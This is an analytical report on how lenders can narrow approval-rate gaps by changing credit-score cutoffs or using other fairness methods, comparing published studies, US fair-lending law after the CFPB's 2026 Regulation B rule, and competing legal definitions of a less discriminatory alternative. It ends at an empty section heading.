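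In the latest period, the most profitable single cutoff would have approved 85 per cent of good borrowers in lower-income areas and 91 per cent in other areas. Meursault and colleagues then lowered the cutoff for lower-income areas until the two rates matched. They did not raise the cutoff for other areas because they didn't want to make anyone worse off, although Hardt, Price and Srebro's original procedure would have raised it slightly for a little more profit. Across all the later data, closing the gap reduced simulated profit by about 0.6 per cent.

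Among people in lower-income areas, the share who got a loan and repaid it rose from 58.6 to 68.2 per cent, and the share who got one and defaulted rose from 2.3 to 4.1 per cent. Default can lead to debt collection, court action and a much lower credit score, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*. These shares imply that about 16 per cent of the extra borrowers defaulted. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when 20 per cent of borrowers default, so the extra loans should have added to profit. This seems inconsistent with the reported 0.6 per cent fall in profit, which is better read as a small cost than a precise one. The simulation also treats everyone with a credit file as an applicant and uses their existing accounts to stand in for the new loan.

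Ying and Thomas (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Credit Lending Models Using Subgroup Threshold Optimization*, set separate cutoffs for men and women using data from the consumer lender Home Credit. Their model predicted default, and they compared how often those predictions were right for each sex. With a cutoff of a 50 per cent chance of default for everyone, 77.1 per cent of the men the model would have refused did default, against 68.4 per cent of the women. Raising the women's cutoff to 65 per cent, which lowers the chance of repayment they need from 50 per cent to 35, increased the figure for women to 76.4 per cent. This cut the gap by about 92 per cent, from 8.8 points to 0.7.

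This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ying and Thomas didn't measure profit, and if the scores are accurate, the women they newly approved were more likely to default than to repay. Their measure also averages over everyone refused, so it has the same flaw as the outcome test. A single cutoff on a perfectly calibrated score would produce such a gap if the refused women scored closer to the cutoff than the refused men.

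Kozodoi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, applying eight methods to seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 borrowers each. They compared applicants under 25 with older ones. The table shows six of the methods, with their average changes relative to a model trained only to predict. The last column divides the reduction in the approval gap by the percentage of profit lost.

| Method | Type | Change in profit | Cut in approval gap | Cut in error-rate gap | Cut in approval gap per 1% of profit |
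|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Changes the data | −23.0% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 2.9 |
| Prejudice remover | Penalty in training | −4.3% | 11.5% | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| Reject option | Adjusts decisions by group | −30.7% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 2.4 |
| Adversarial training | Two networks | −13.9% | 9.4% | 3.0% | 0.7 |
| Equalised odds | Adjusts decisions by group | −59.7% | 25.8% | −11.1% | 0.4 |
| Meta fair algorithm | Constraint in training | −7.3% | −7.5% | −20.9% | None |

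A negative cut means that the gap grew. The reject option takes everyone whose score falls in an uncertain band around 50 per cent, approves those from the disadvantaged group and refuses the rest. This puts the disadvantaged group's cutoff at the bottom of the band and everyone else's at the top, so the method that narrowed the gaps most is a form of group-specific cutoff. The prejudice remover looks slightly more efficient than the reject option per unit of profit lost, but it made a much smaller change, and small changes cost less profit for each unit of gap closed. Equalised odds slightly widened the error-rate gap it was designed to close. One likely reason is that young applicants were only 2 to 20 per cent of each dataset, which makes their error rates hard to estimate.

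Across all the methods, Kozodoi and colleagues found that a lender could bring the error-rate gap below 0.2 by giving up an average of 4.9 per cent of profit, while removing the gap entirely cost more than 35 per cent. These figures assume that a default costs on average 27.5 cents per euro lent and a repaid loan earns 26.6, so a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would face different costs. They didn't test the simplest option, a different single cutoff on the original model.

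Kpatcha (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Machine Learning-Based Probability of Default Modeling*, tested a single cutoff for all applicants. Kpatcha tried every value and scored each on a weighted mix of accuracy and five fairness measures. The lender can set the weight anywhere from accuracy alone to fairness alone. The main test used 32,581 synthetic loan records and compared borrowers charged more than about 10.2 per cent interest with those charged less, although interest rate is not a protected attribute. Moving from the standard 50 per cent cutoff to a compromise cutoff changed the shortfall from the ideal as follows.

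| Model | Highest acceptable chance of default | Accuracy shortfall | Fairness shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 45% | 25% smaller | 12% larger |
| Random forest | 52% | 9% larger | 3% smaller |
| XGBoost | 38% | 84% smaller | 18% smaller |

Only XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, became both fairer and more accurate, and it did so with a stricter cutoff. When fairness was the only aim, the best cutoff for the logistic regression was a default probability of about 85 per cent, which means approving nearly everyone. Kpatcha also ran a test by sex on the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 past loans. The random forest improved in both fairness and accuracy, by between a fifth and about a quarter. The logistic regression lost accuracy in both of Kpatcha's accounts of the test, but the accounts differ on fairness, with one reporting a modest gain and the other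 a loss. Kpatcha's results confirm that a single cutoff can help or hurt depending on the model, but they don't show what any improvement costs the lender, because neither test measured profit.

### The hidden cutoff shift

A lender can also narrow a gap by neutralising a feature that stands in for sex or race, but this can shift the effective cutoff unnoticed. Suppose a score adds 10 points for having a telephone, and 60 of 100 applicants have one. If the lender treats everyone as having a telephone, the other 40 gain 10 points. If it treats nobody as having one, the 60 lose 10 points. Both versions rank the applicants identically, but every score is 10 points higher in the first. With the cutoff unchanged, the lender approves more people under the first version, just as if it had kept the second and lowered the cutoff by 10 points.

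Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, neutralise features by giving every applicant the same value for them and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They used the German Credit data, in which 35 per cent of the 310 women and 28 per cent of the 690 men defaulted. One of their models, a decision tree that did not use sex, approved 828 of the 1,000 applicants. It failed a statistical test of whether it approved men and women at the same rate, with a p-value of 0.02 (a value below 0.05 counts as a failure). They measured the model's errors as twice the share of defaulters approved plus the share of good borrowers refused, which came to 1.19.

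They then neutralised one feature at a time and reported the results both with the original cutoff and with the cutoff adjusted to bring the number of loans back towards 828.

| Feature and the value given to everyone | Loans, same cutoff | p-value | Cost | Loans, adjusted cutoff | p-value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan purpose, code A40 | 753 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 814 | 0.18 | 1.29 |
| Savings, code A61 | 812 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 831 | 0.63 | 1.31 |
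| Credit history, code A34 | 887 | 0.52 | 1.39 | 840 | 0.02 | 1.27 |
| Loan purpose, code A49 | 830 | 0.09 | 1.28 | 830 | 0.09 | 1.28 |

With the cutoff unchanged, the model in the first row passes the test and costs 9 per cent less than the original, but it also makes 75 fewer loans. At 814 loans, it costs 9 per cent more than the original. The credit history change passes the test only because it approves 59 more people, and at 840 loans it fails. The change in the last row hardly affects the number of loans, so its 8 per cent increase in cost is a better estimate of what the improvement costs.

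Adjusting the cutoff doesn't always work. A decision tree gives many applicants the same score, so a small change in the cutoff may change nothing or add a large block of people. When Hurlin and colleagues treated everyone as having no telephone, the closest they could get to 828 approvals was 774, so the model's 8 per cent saving in cost can't be separated from the fall in lending. They also tested this model on the same 1,000 loans they had used to build it. Passing a test with 310 women doesn't prove that approval rates are equal.

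Hurlin and colleagues conclude that their method still works at a constant number of loans, and that is true of some of their combinations. But their table also shows why any comparison between fairness methods needs to account for the number of approvals. If one method approves more people than another, part of the difference in their approval gaps comes from a lower cutoff. Ying and Thomas approved more women and reported no loan totals, and Kozodoi and colleagues' averages don't include the number of loans either. A lender comparing a direct method with its current model should first adjust one of them until both approve the same number of people, then compare gaps and profit.

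### Cost and data requirements

The hypothetical lender compares all three approaches from the same starting point, a single cutoff of 80 per cent and a 20-point gap in approval rates. The group-blind model in the table favours renters in the 65 per cent band, where renters again make up a third of group A's applicants and three-quarters of group B's.

| Change | Extra loans | Profit lost | Gap closed | Profit lost per point | Group data to develop it | Group data for each decision |
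|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the single cutoff to 65% | 320 | 240 | 8 points | 30 | Totals for past applicants | None |
| Use a model trained to favour renters | 190 | 142.5 | 11 points | 13 | Each past borrower's group | None |
| Lower only B's cutoff to 65% | 200 | 150 | 20 points | 7.5 | Totals for past applicants | Each applicant's group |

The single cutoff costs four times as much per point as the separate one. The group-blind model's figure is probably too favourable, because real training would change scores in every band and push some safe applicants below the cutoff. In Kozodoi and colleagues' tests, reweighing was as efficient as separate cutoffs but adversarial training was far less efficient, so the middle row represents a wide range of results. The cost per point leaves out one advantage of the single cutoff, which is that the 320 extra loans include 120 to people in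 group A, 78 of whom will repay.

Data requirements can rule out a method. Lenders outside the mortgage market mostly have to estimate race, and under separate cutoffs each wrong estimate would apply the wrong cutoff to an applicant. Wrong estimates in training data make a group-blind model less effective at narrowing the gap. With a single cutoff, lenders use the estimates only to calculate group totals, so errors distort only the measurement of the gap. Meursault and colleagues avoided the problem by using neighbourhood income, which requires only an address, but a lower cutoff for poorer neighbourhoods also helps well-off residents and misses poorer people who live elsewhere.

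A lender that sets separate cutoffs by race, sex and age also needs one for every combination. Five racial groups, two sexes and two age bands make 20 combinations, some with too few past borrowers to set a cutoff reliably. Of the methods Kozodoi and colleagues reviewed, only adversarial training and the reject option could equalise error rates for several protected attributes at once. A single cutoff doesn't require dividing applicants into groups, but the value that narrows the gap by race may widen the gap by age, and the lender has no second cutoff to correct it.

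The methods also differ in how much of the lender's system they change. Adding a penalty or constraint to training, or using adversarial training, means replacing the scoring model, which Kozodoi and colleagues note may require a regulator's approval. Separate cutoffs and a new single cutoff both use the existing scores, but separate cutoffs make decisions depend on an applicant's group, which carries more legal risk in the United States.

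## Which laws still require a less discriminatory alternative

A refused applicant can make a legal argument for a lower cutoff only under a law that allows disparate impact claims. As of December 2026, whether such a law applies depends on the type of loan and the state.

| Law | Credit covered | Disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All consumer and business credit | Disputed: the regulation rules them out, and the Supreme Court has never decided |
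| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans | Allowed since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision |
| State laws | Varies, often including credit cards, car loans and personal loans | Allowed in some states |

Suppose the invented lender's group A is white and its group B is Black. If the lender makes mortgages, a refused Black applicant anywhere in the country can bring a disparate impact claim. If it issues credit cards, a refused Black applicant in New Jersey can rely on state law. Mississippi is the only state with no credit discrimination statute, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center. A card applicant there would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

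### The effects test, 1977 to 2026

Regulation B sets out what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires of lenders. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, then responsible for the regulation, added a footnote saying that Congress had intended an "effects test", or disparate impact test, to apply to judgments of creditworthiness. The Board based this on committee reports. According to the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, courts and agencies could judge a lender by the results of its conduct and not only by its intentions. The report named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides, especially on which side has to prove what.

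Under the official commentary on the regulation, a neutral practice that fell more heavily on a protected group could be unlawful unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate effects. The commentary's example was a minimum income cutoff for an overdraft that would exclude more women and minority applicants. The cutoff would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Under another comment, the test could also apply to neutral factors in credit scoring systems.

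The CFPB took over the regulation in 2011 and kept this language until its final rule of 22 April 2026 took effect on 21 July. The regulation now reads that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The new commentary makes an exception for neutral criteria that stand in for a protected attribute and that a lender designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that attribute.

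Under the CFPB's reading, a lender still breaks the law if it sets a high cutoff to keep out Black applicants. A lender without that motive does not break the law, even if a lower cutoff would serve it equally well. The invented lender, for example, earns the same profit with its cutoff at 90 or 80 per cent, but has a better adverse impact ratio at 80. A plaintiff could have used that comparison to challenge the cutoff of 90 under the old commentary, but under the new one it matters only if it helps to prove intent.

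### The argument over the Act's wording

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other protected attributes. The CFPB argues that these words concern a creditor's reasons, not the results of its practices. It relies on the Supreme Court's statement in *Inclusive Communities* that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The employment statute in *Griggs* forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB finds no similar phrase in ECOA.

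*Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a case about age discrimination at work, supports this approach. One paragraph of the employment statute includes the phrase "otherwise adversely affect" and another does not. A plurality of the justices found that the paragraph with the phrase allows disparate impact claims. The justices who rejected that reading agreed with the plurality that the other paragraph does not allow them.

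The Fair Housing Act's lending provision offers the best textual argument that a general lending law can cover disparate impact without mentioning effects. The provision forbids discrimination in making home loans available and in their terms. It doesn't mention effects, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. Congress could presumably have covered disparate impact in lending generally the same way.

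The CFPB answers that the Court relied on the surrounding text. An exemption in the same section lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected attributes. An appraiser who valued a house lower because of its local schools would not be acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the law covered neutral practices. The credit act has exemptions too, but the CFPB says they excuse only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound scoring system.

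The Court also cited *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), which concerned federal aid for desegregating schools. One part of the aid statute referred to practices that result in disproportionate demotions of minority staff, and another referred only to discrimination. The Court applied the same standard to both because they were closely connected. The CFPB says the credit act has no comparable provision that could affect how the general ban is read.

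Opponents of the rule also note that courts setting punitive damages under the credit act consider how far the creditor's violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB replies that the phrase may distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. Opponents also point out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination, but this is weak evidence because bills fail for many reasons.

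Their strongest evidence is the legislative history. The CFPB itself notes that Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976, so the lawmakers who passed the current text had a Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the rule object that Congress wrote the ban on discrimination in 1974, two years before the report, but the re-enactment weakens that objection. The CFPB's better argument is that the Supreme Court has never found disparate impact liability based on legislative history alone.

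Appeals court decisions support the opponents less than fifty years of practice might suggest. The Ninth Circuit accepted disparate impact claims under the credit act in *Miller v. American Express* (1982), and the Fifth Circuit did so in a 1987 decision that the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds. The CFPB says neither court analysed the statutory text. The Sixth and D.C. Circuits assumed, without deciding, that such claims were possible. By contrast, all nine appeals courts that had considered the Fair Housing Act accepted disparate impact claims before Congress amended it in 1988, and the Supreme Court treated that agreement as evidence that Congress approved of them.

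The Fair Housing Act's lending provision is worded much like the credit act, so the textual argument is closer than the CFPB suggests. But a Supreme Court that puts text first could easily accept the CFPB's distinction. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, expects the question to reach the Court and thinks its conservative majority may well reject disparate impact under the credit act.

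### Courts decide what the Act means

Federal courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves. The CFPB supports its rule by citing the decision's statement that a statute has a "single, best meaning", but judges don't have to accept the CFPB's view of that meaning. A trade group that favoured deleting the effects test asked the CFPB to do only that and leave the rest to the courts. The CFPB added its own statement anyway, while accepting that courts have the final word.

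*Loper Bright* also weakens the old regulation, because courts don't have to defer to the Federal Reserve's 1977 reading either. But the decision lets judges give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after a law passed and held to consistently, which helps the 1977 reading more than the 2026 one.

A card applicant can therefore still sue under the Act for disparate impact and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation. The lender may have a defence, because the Act protects creditors that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That defence would not cover decisions made before 21 July 2026, when the regulation still contained the effects test. Applicants generally have five years to sue.

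Two lawsuits ask federal courts to set the rule aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) filed one in Washington on 27 May 2026, joined by the community reinvestment group Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test their models for disparities. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the CFPB and its acting director, Russell Vought, as defendants. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB did not properly weigh costs and benefits or consult small businesses, that 32 days was too short for comments, and that Vought had no authority to issue the rule. The CFPB says the number and detail of the comments show that people had enough time.

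The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. Both sides agreed to have Judge Beryl Howell decide it without a trial, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their case as widening the legal battle. Rouzer explains that the plaintiffs also challenge the rule's new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. NCLC, whose criticism of the rule appears above, is helping to represent them.

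Appeals from the two cases would go to different courts, which could disagree. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear the Washington appeal, noted in 2006 that the credit act has no wording about effects. If a judge struck down the rule only because the CFPB followed a faulty procedure, the old effects test would return to the regulation, but the ruling would not settle whether the act itself allows disparate impact claims.

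### Mortgages

The CFPB's rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act. As NCLC notes, that Act covers loans to buy, build on, repair or improve a home, and any loan secured by one, including a home equity line of credit. Lower courts must follow *Inclusive Communities* whatever an agency says, so plaintiffs can still bring a disparate impact claim against a mortgage lender's cutoff and argue that another cutoff would be less discriminatory.

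The Fair Housing Act protects families with children but does not cover age, which is an important gap. Young people tend to have much lower credit scores than older people, but federal disparate impact law gives a young mortgage applicant no clear way to challenge a cutoff for that reason, because only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age.

HUD adopted a disparate impact rule for housing in 2013, and a 2023 version is now in force. A federal district court upheld the 2023 version in September 2023, and the challengers appealed. But in December 2025, HUD told the appeals court that it had drafted a replacement, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed to remove the rule altogether, and the proposal appears to still be pending.

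Lenders would still face disparate impact liability if HUD removed its rule. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that disparate impact claims would survive but become more complex and harder to bring, since courts alone would have to work out the details. One of those details is the burden of proof on less discriminatory alternatives, which HUD's regulation places on the plaintiff. Without the regulation, plaintiffs could argue again that the lender should have to prove no such alternative existed.

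### Federal agencies stop enforcing

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot change a statute, but it can direct the agencies that enforce one. Several have acted on it:

- The bank regulators stopped looking for it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the FDIC removed disparate impact from their examination manuals, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026).
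- HUD told its staff in September 2025 to give priority to claims of intentional discrimination, according to National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.
- The Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds in December 2025. These rules did not govern ordinary lending.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit act against many lenders that are not banks, has ended its disparate impact enforcement, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August.

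This retreat from federal enforcement may matter more to lenders than the change in the regulation. A mortgage lender with a large racial gap in approvals is as liable as it was in 2024 but much less likely to face a federal case, and private plaintiffs lack a regulator's budget and access to lenders' records. A later president could revoke the order and have regulators examine decisions that lenders are making now.

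### State law

State courts interpret state statutes, so the CFPB's reading of the federal act does not bind them. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. Some state laws protect more attributes than the federal acts do, and they can cover credit cards, car loans and personal loans. But not every state statute allows disparate impact claims. Some courts have accepted them, some regulators have written them into rules, and in other states the question is unsettled.

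The *September White Paper* (2026) from the American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in a letter that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. NFHA (2026) says that attorneys general from fourteen states issued guidance in September confirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights law, including in lending.

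Attorneys general had already opposed the CFPB's proposal in a letter that, according to the law firm Orrick (2025), argued that the credit act authorises disparate impact claims and that the CFPB was wrong to assume consumers would remain broadly protected without them. *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* (2026), advice to lenders from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes state attorneys general as writing rules, suing lenders and collecting settlements that sometimes run counter to federal policy.

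New Jersey has gone furthest in codifying disparate impact. In December 2025, its civil rights agency adopted rules on how the doctrine applies under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending, housing and employment. According to the NewsLink Group, a trade publisher, the state has also issued guidance on artificial intelligence that calls for lenders to explain their models more fully than federal law requires.

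In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, for $2.5 million. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model for refinancing loans disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the default rate among former students of the applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to set up testing and internal controls. The case concerned an input to the model, not the cutoff, and because it settled, no court ruled on the legal theory. Still, it shows that a state may treat a failure to test for disparities as a problem in its own right.

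In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), which arose from a New York inquiry into racial differences in mortgage lending, the Supreme Court held that state attorneys general can also sue national banks to enforce state fair lending laws. They cannot subpoena a bank's records on their own authority, which makes it harder to find out how a bank's cutoff affects different groups before suing.

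Lenders that operate nationally can respond to these differences by setting a separate cutoff for each state, because where an applicant lives is not itself a protected attribute, or by choosing one cutoff that they could defend in the strictest state. Some commenters on the CFPB's proposal expected compliance programmes to change little, since the Fair Housing Act and state law would still expose banks to disparate impact claims.

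### Indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British and EU law call disparate impact "indirect discrimination" and place more of the burden on the lender. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice that puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the lender can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2012), an employment case, the UK Supreme Court said that a proportionate measure must be appropriate and reasonably necessary, which depends partly on whether non-discriminatory alternatives were available. EU directives on race and sex apply a similar test to goods and services, including credit, and require the means to be "appropriate and necessary". A lender defending its cutoff would therefore have to explain why a less discriminatory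 one would not have worked, whereas under HUD's rule in the United States the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Protection against age discrimination is again weaker, because the EU directives on age cover employment but not lending, and Britain has a broad age exception for financial services.

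## Whether a different cutoff counts as a less discriminatory alternative

Where the law still allows disparate impact claims, a plaintiff can propose a lower cutoff as a less discriminatory alternative, but must show that it would reduce the disparity and still serve the lender's business. The reduction is fairly easy to show, because the lender has every applicant's score and can count how many more people in each group the new cutoff would approve. It is harder to tell whether the new cutoff would serve the business, because the same cutoff might leave profit unchanged, produce more correct decisions and approve more people who default, and Congress has never specified which of these matters.

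### Testing a cutoff against the published definitions

Several researchers have written the requirement as formulas for comparing two models, and these also work for two cutoffs on one model. The table gives the figures, with both groups combined, for the invented lender with five score bands, which gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. A correct decision means approving someone who would repay or refusing someone who would default.

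| Cutoff | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Correct decisions | Profit | Gap in approval rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63.8% | 7.1% | 48% | 450 | 20 |
| 90% | 38.1% | 17.6% | 66% | 675 | 25 |
| 80% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 77% | 675 | 20 |
| 65% | 7.1% | 60.5% | 82% | 435 | 12 |
| 40% (approve everyone) | 0% | 100% | 79% | −125 | 0 |

Gillis and colleagues accept an alternative only if it neither refuses a larger share of good borrowers nor approves a larger share of defaulters than the existing model. Such an alternative can't reduce profit, whatever the lender's costs are, because profit falls only if the lender approves fewer good borrowers or more defaulters.

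Lowering the cutoff approves more defaulters unless everyone newly approved would repay, and raising it refuses more good borrowers unless everyone newly refused would default. Since this rarely happens with real scores, a pure cutoff change practically never qualifies under this definition. When the invented lender lowers its cutoff from 90 per cent to 80, it approves 34 per cent of defaulters instead of 18, so the new cutoff doesn't qualify, even though profit is 675 either way. The condition is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to protect profit.

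Gillis and colleagues chose it because a test based on overall accuracy would accept models that hurt the lender by swapping one kind of error for the other. They treat the balance between the two errors, which the cutoff sets, as the lender's decision, and look for a better ranking of applicants at that balance. They allow some slack, which was half a percentage point when the original model was a random forest. For the invented lender, half a point allows two extra defaulters, or about ten more loans in the 80 per cent band. Lowering the cutoff from 90 per cent to 80 would need 16.5 points of slack.

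In their own experiments, the condition usually failed on new data. They ran 18 searches for a better model, using three public datasets, two kinds of starting model and three sets of market conditions. Every search found a model with a smaller gap between groups in the share of good applicants refused, and the gap was still smaller on new data in 15 cases. But only two of the 18 alternatives kept both error rates at or below the original's on that data. Thirteen refused fewer good applicants and approved more bad ones, as a lower cutoff would. In one search on the German Credit data, the alternative reduced the share of good borrowers refused from 42.4 to 20.9 per cent and raised the share of defaulters approved from 34.4 to 62.3 per cent. That test set had only about 200 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, a model that meets the strict condition on past records can act partly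 as a cutoff change on new applicants.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) does not settle how to weigh one kind of error against another. Its main definition requires an alternative that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in approval rates. A lower cutoff does very well on this test. Lowering it from 90 to 80 per cent raises accuracy from 66 to 77 per cent, and lowering it further to 65 raises accuracy to 82 per cent, while the gap shrinks each time.

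The trouble is that accuracy counts a refused good borrower and an approved defaulter as equally bad, whereas for this lender a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. Approving anyone with a better than even chance of repaying makes the decisions more accurate. Even approving everyone would be more accurate than the 80 per cent cutoff, 79 per cent against 77, and would remove the gap entirely. It would also turn a profit of 675 into a loss of 125. Laufer and colleagues recognise that approving everyone would not meet a firm's objectives, and for their mathematical results they replace accuracy with a measure they call utility:

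utility = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate.

The weight λ determines how much approving defaulters counts against the lender. For the invented lender, utility rises and falls exactly with profit when λ is 1.08 (4 × 425 defaulters ÷ 1,575 good borrowers). Utility is then 0.43 at cutoffs of 90 and 80 per cent, and 0.28 at 65 per cent.

| Change of cutoff | Neither error rate rises | Accuracy doesn't fall | Utility doesn't fall |
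|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 80% to 65% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 80% to approving everyone | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Utility is the best measure for judging a cutoff, provided λ, the cost of a default relative to what a repaid loan earns, is based on the lender's real costs. The result is sensitive to λ. If λ were 4.1 instead of 4, moving the cutoff from 90 per cent to 80 would reduce profit by about 1 per cent and so fail a test that allows no loss. The 65 per cent cutoff would pass only if λ were below 1.86.

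Black and colleagues define equal performance by whatever measure the developer trained the model to optimise, and treat two models as equal if they come within a small margin of each other. This works for comparing models but not cutoffs, because changing the cutoff leaves the model as it was. On a measure such as the AUC, every cutoff therefore performs equally well, including one that approves everyone. The same problem would have arisen with Upstart, an online lender that agreed to let an independent monitor look for alternatives that "maintain the model's predictiveness", since any cutoff maintains it. To compare cutoffs, a court has to look at the lending decisions and how much the lender earns from them.

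Black and colleagues also warn that a firm could define performance so narrowly that no alternative qualifies. The invented lender might announce that its business requires a default rate below 8 per cent. Its rate is 7.1 per cent with a cutoff of 90 and 10.4 per cent with a cutoff of 80, so the lower cutoff would fail. Black and colleagues argue that courts should not defer to such definitions and that a company pleading business necessity should have to justify its measure of performance. This matters a great deal for cutoffs, because choosing a target default rate is nearly the same as choosing a cutoff.

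### Which cutoff is less discriminatory

Laufer and colleagues measure disparity by the difference between approval rates, and the choice of measure can also decide whether a new cutoff counts as less discriminatory. If the invented lender lowers its cutoff from 95 per cent to 80, its profit rises by half, from 450 to 675, its adverse impact ratio improves from 0.50 to 0.75, and the number of people approved in group B triples. But the gap in approval rates is 20 points at both cutoffs, so the change would not count as less discriminatory under Laufer and colleagues' definition.

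A stricter cutoff can also look less discriminatory. Gillis and colleagues simulated a tightening of credit by raising the cutoff on the same logistic regression model, and measured the gap between groups in the share of good applicants refused. They expected stricter cutoffs to widen disparities. The gap shrank in only one of three datasets on the data they used for the search, but in all three on new data. For example, the gap on new data between people with thin and thick credit files fell from 10.2 to 7.1 percentage points. But the lender refused 72.5 per cent of good borrowers instead of 51.2, so the groups became more alike mainly because more people in both were refused. A plaintiff who wants a loan would be unlikely to propose this alternative.

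In theory, a decision rule with no gap in approval rates nearly always exists. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a rule is available with no loss of utility whenever the original model's utility is below a threshold, which depends on the sizes of the groups, their repayment rates and λ. For the invented lender, the threshold is 0.94, far above its utility of 0.43. But the proof assumes knowledge of who will repay, and they caution that a realistic model may not reach every such point. A lender that can only move its cutoff has far fewer options. For this lender, no single cutoff between approving everyone and approving no one equalises approval rates.

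Retraining a model can sometimes reduce disparity without lowering profit, which changing the cutoff can't do. Laufer and colleagues retrained a random forest up to 100 times on resampled data and kept the version with the smallest gap in approval rates. On a public dataset for predicting people's incomes, this reduced the gap by only about one percentage point and raised utility slightly. On the German Credit data, it made no reliable difference.

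### Evidence the parties would need

Laufer and colleagues ask for a reasonable projection of how an alternative would perform, because a plaintiff can always find a rule that looks better on existing records. For example, a rule could approve exactly those past borrowers who repaid, plus everyone who applied after the lender adopted its model. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity on the new ones, but it would be useless for the next applicant. Developers guard against this by testing models on held-back data, but a court has no such data. Laufer and colleagues therefore suggest that courts ask whether a proposed model is reasonable and be wary of replacing a simple model with a complicated one.

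A cutoff change should raise little suspicion of merely fitting quirks in past records, because it alters only one number in a model the lender already uses. It is uncertain how well the newly approved applicants would repay, since the lender never lent to them. The plaintiff can therefore prove the effect on approval rates from real applications but has to estimate the effect on profit.

The date of the evidence also matters. Suppose the records that the invented lender used to set its cutoff showed the same approval gap at 90 per cent and at 80, but later applicants had a gap of 25 points at 90 and 20 at 80. The lender had no reason to prefer 80 based on the earlier records, but 80 is the less discriminatory choice based on all of them. Laufer and colleagues think earlier data are the better guide to whether a firm did something wrong, and all the data the better guide to what it should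 do next. They leave this for courts to settle. The conflict is less severe for a cutoff than for a model, because a cutoff is easy to change. A lender that reviews a year of new applications and keeps its cutoff at 90 has made a new decision with the later data in hand.

### How much worse an alternative may be

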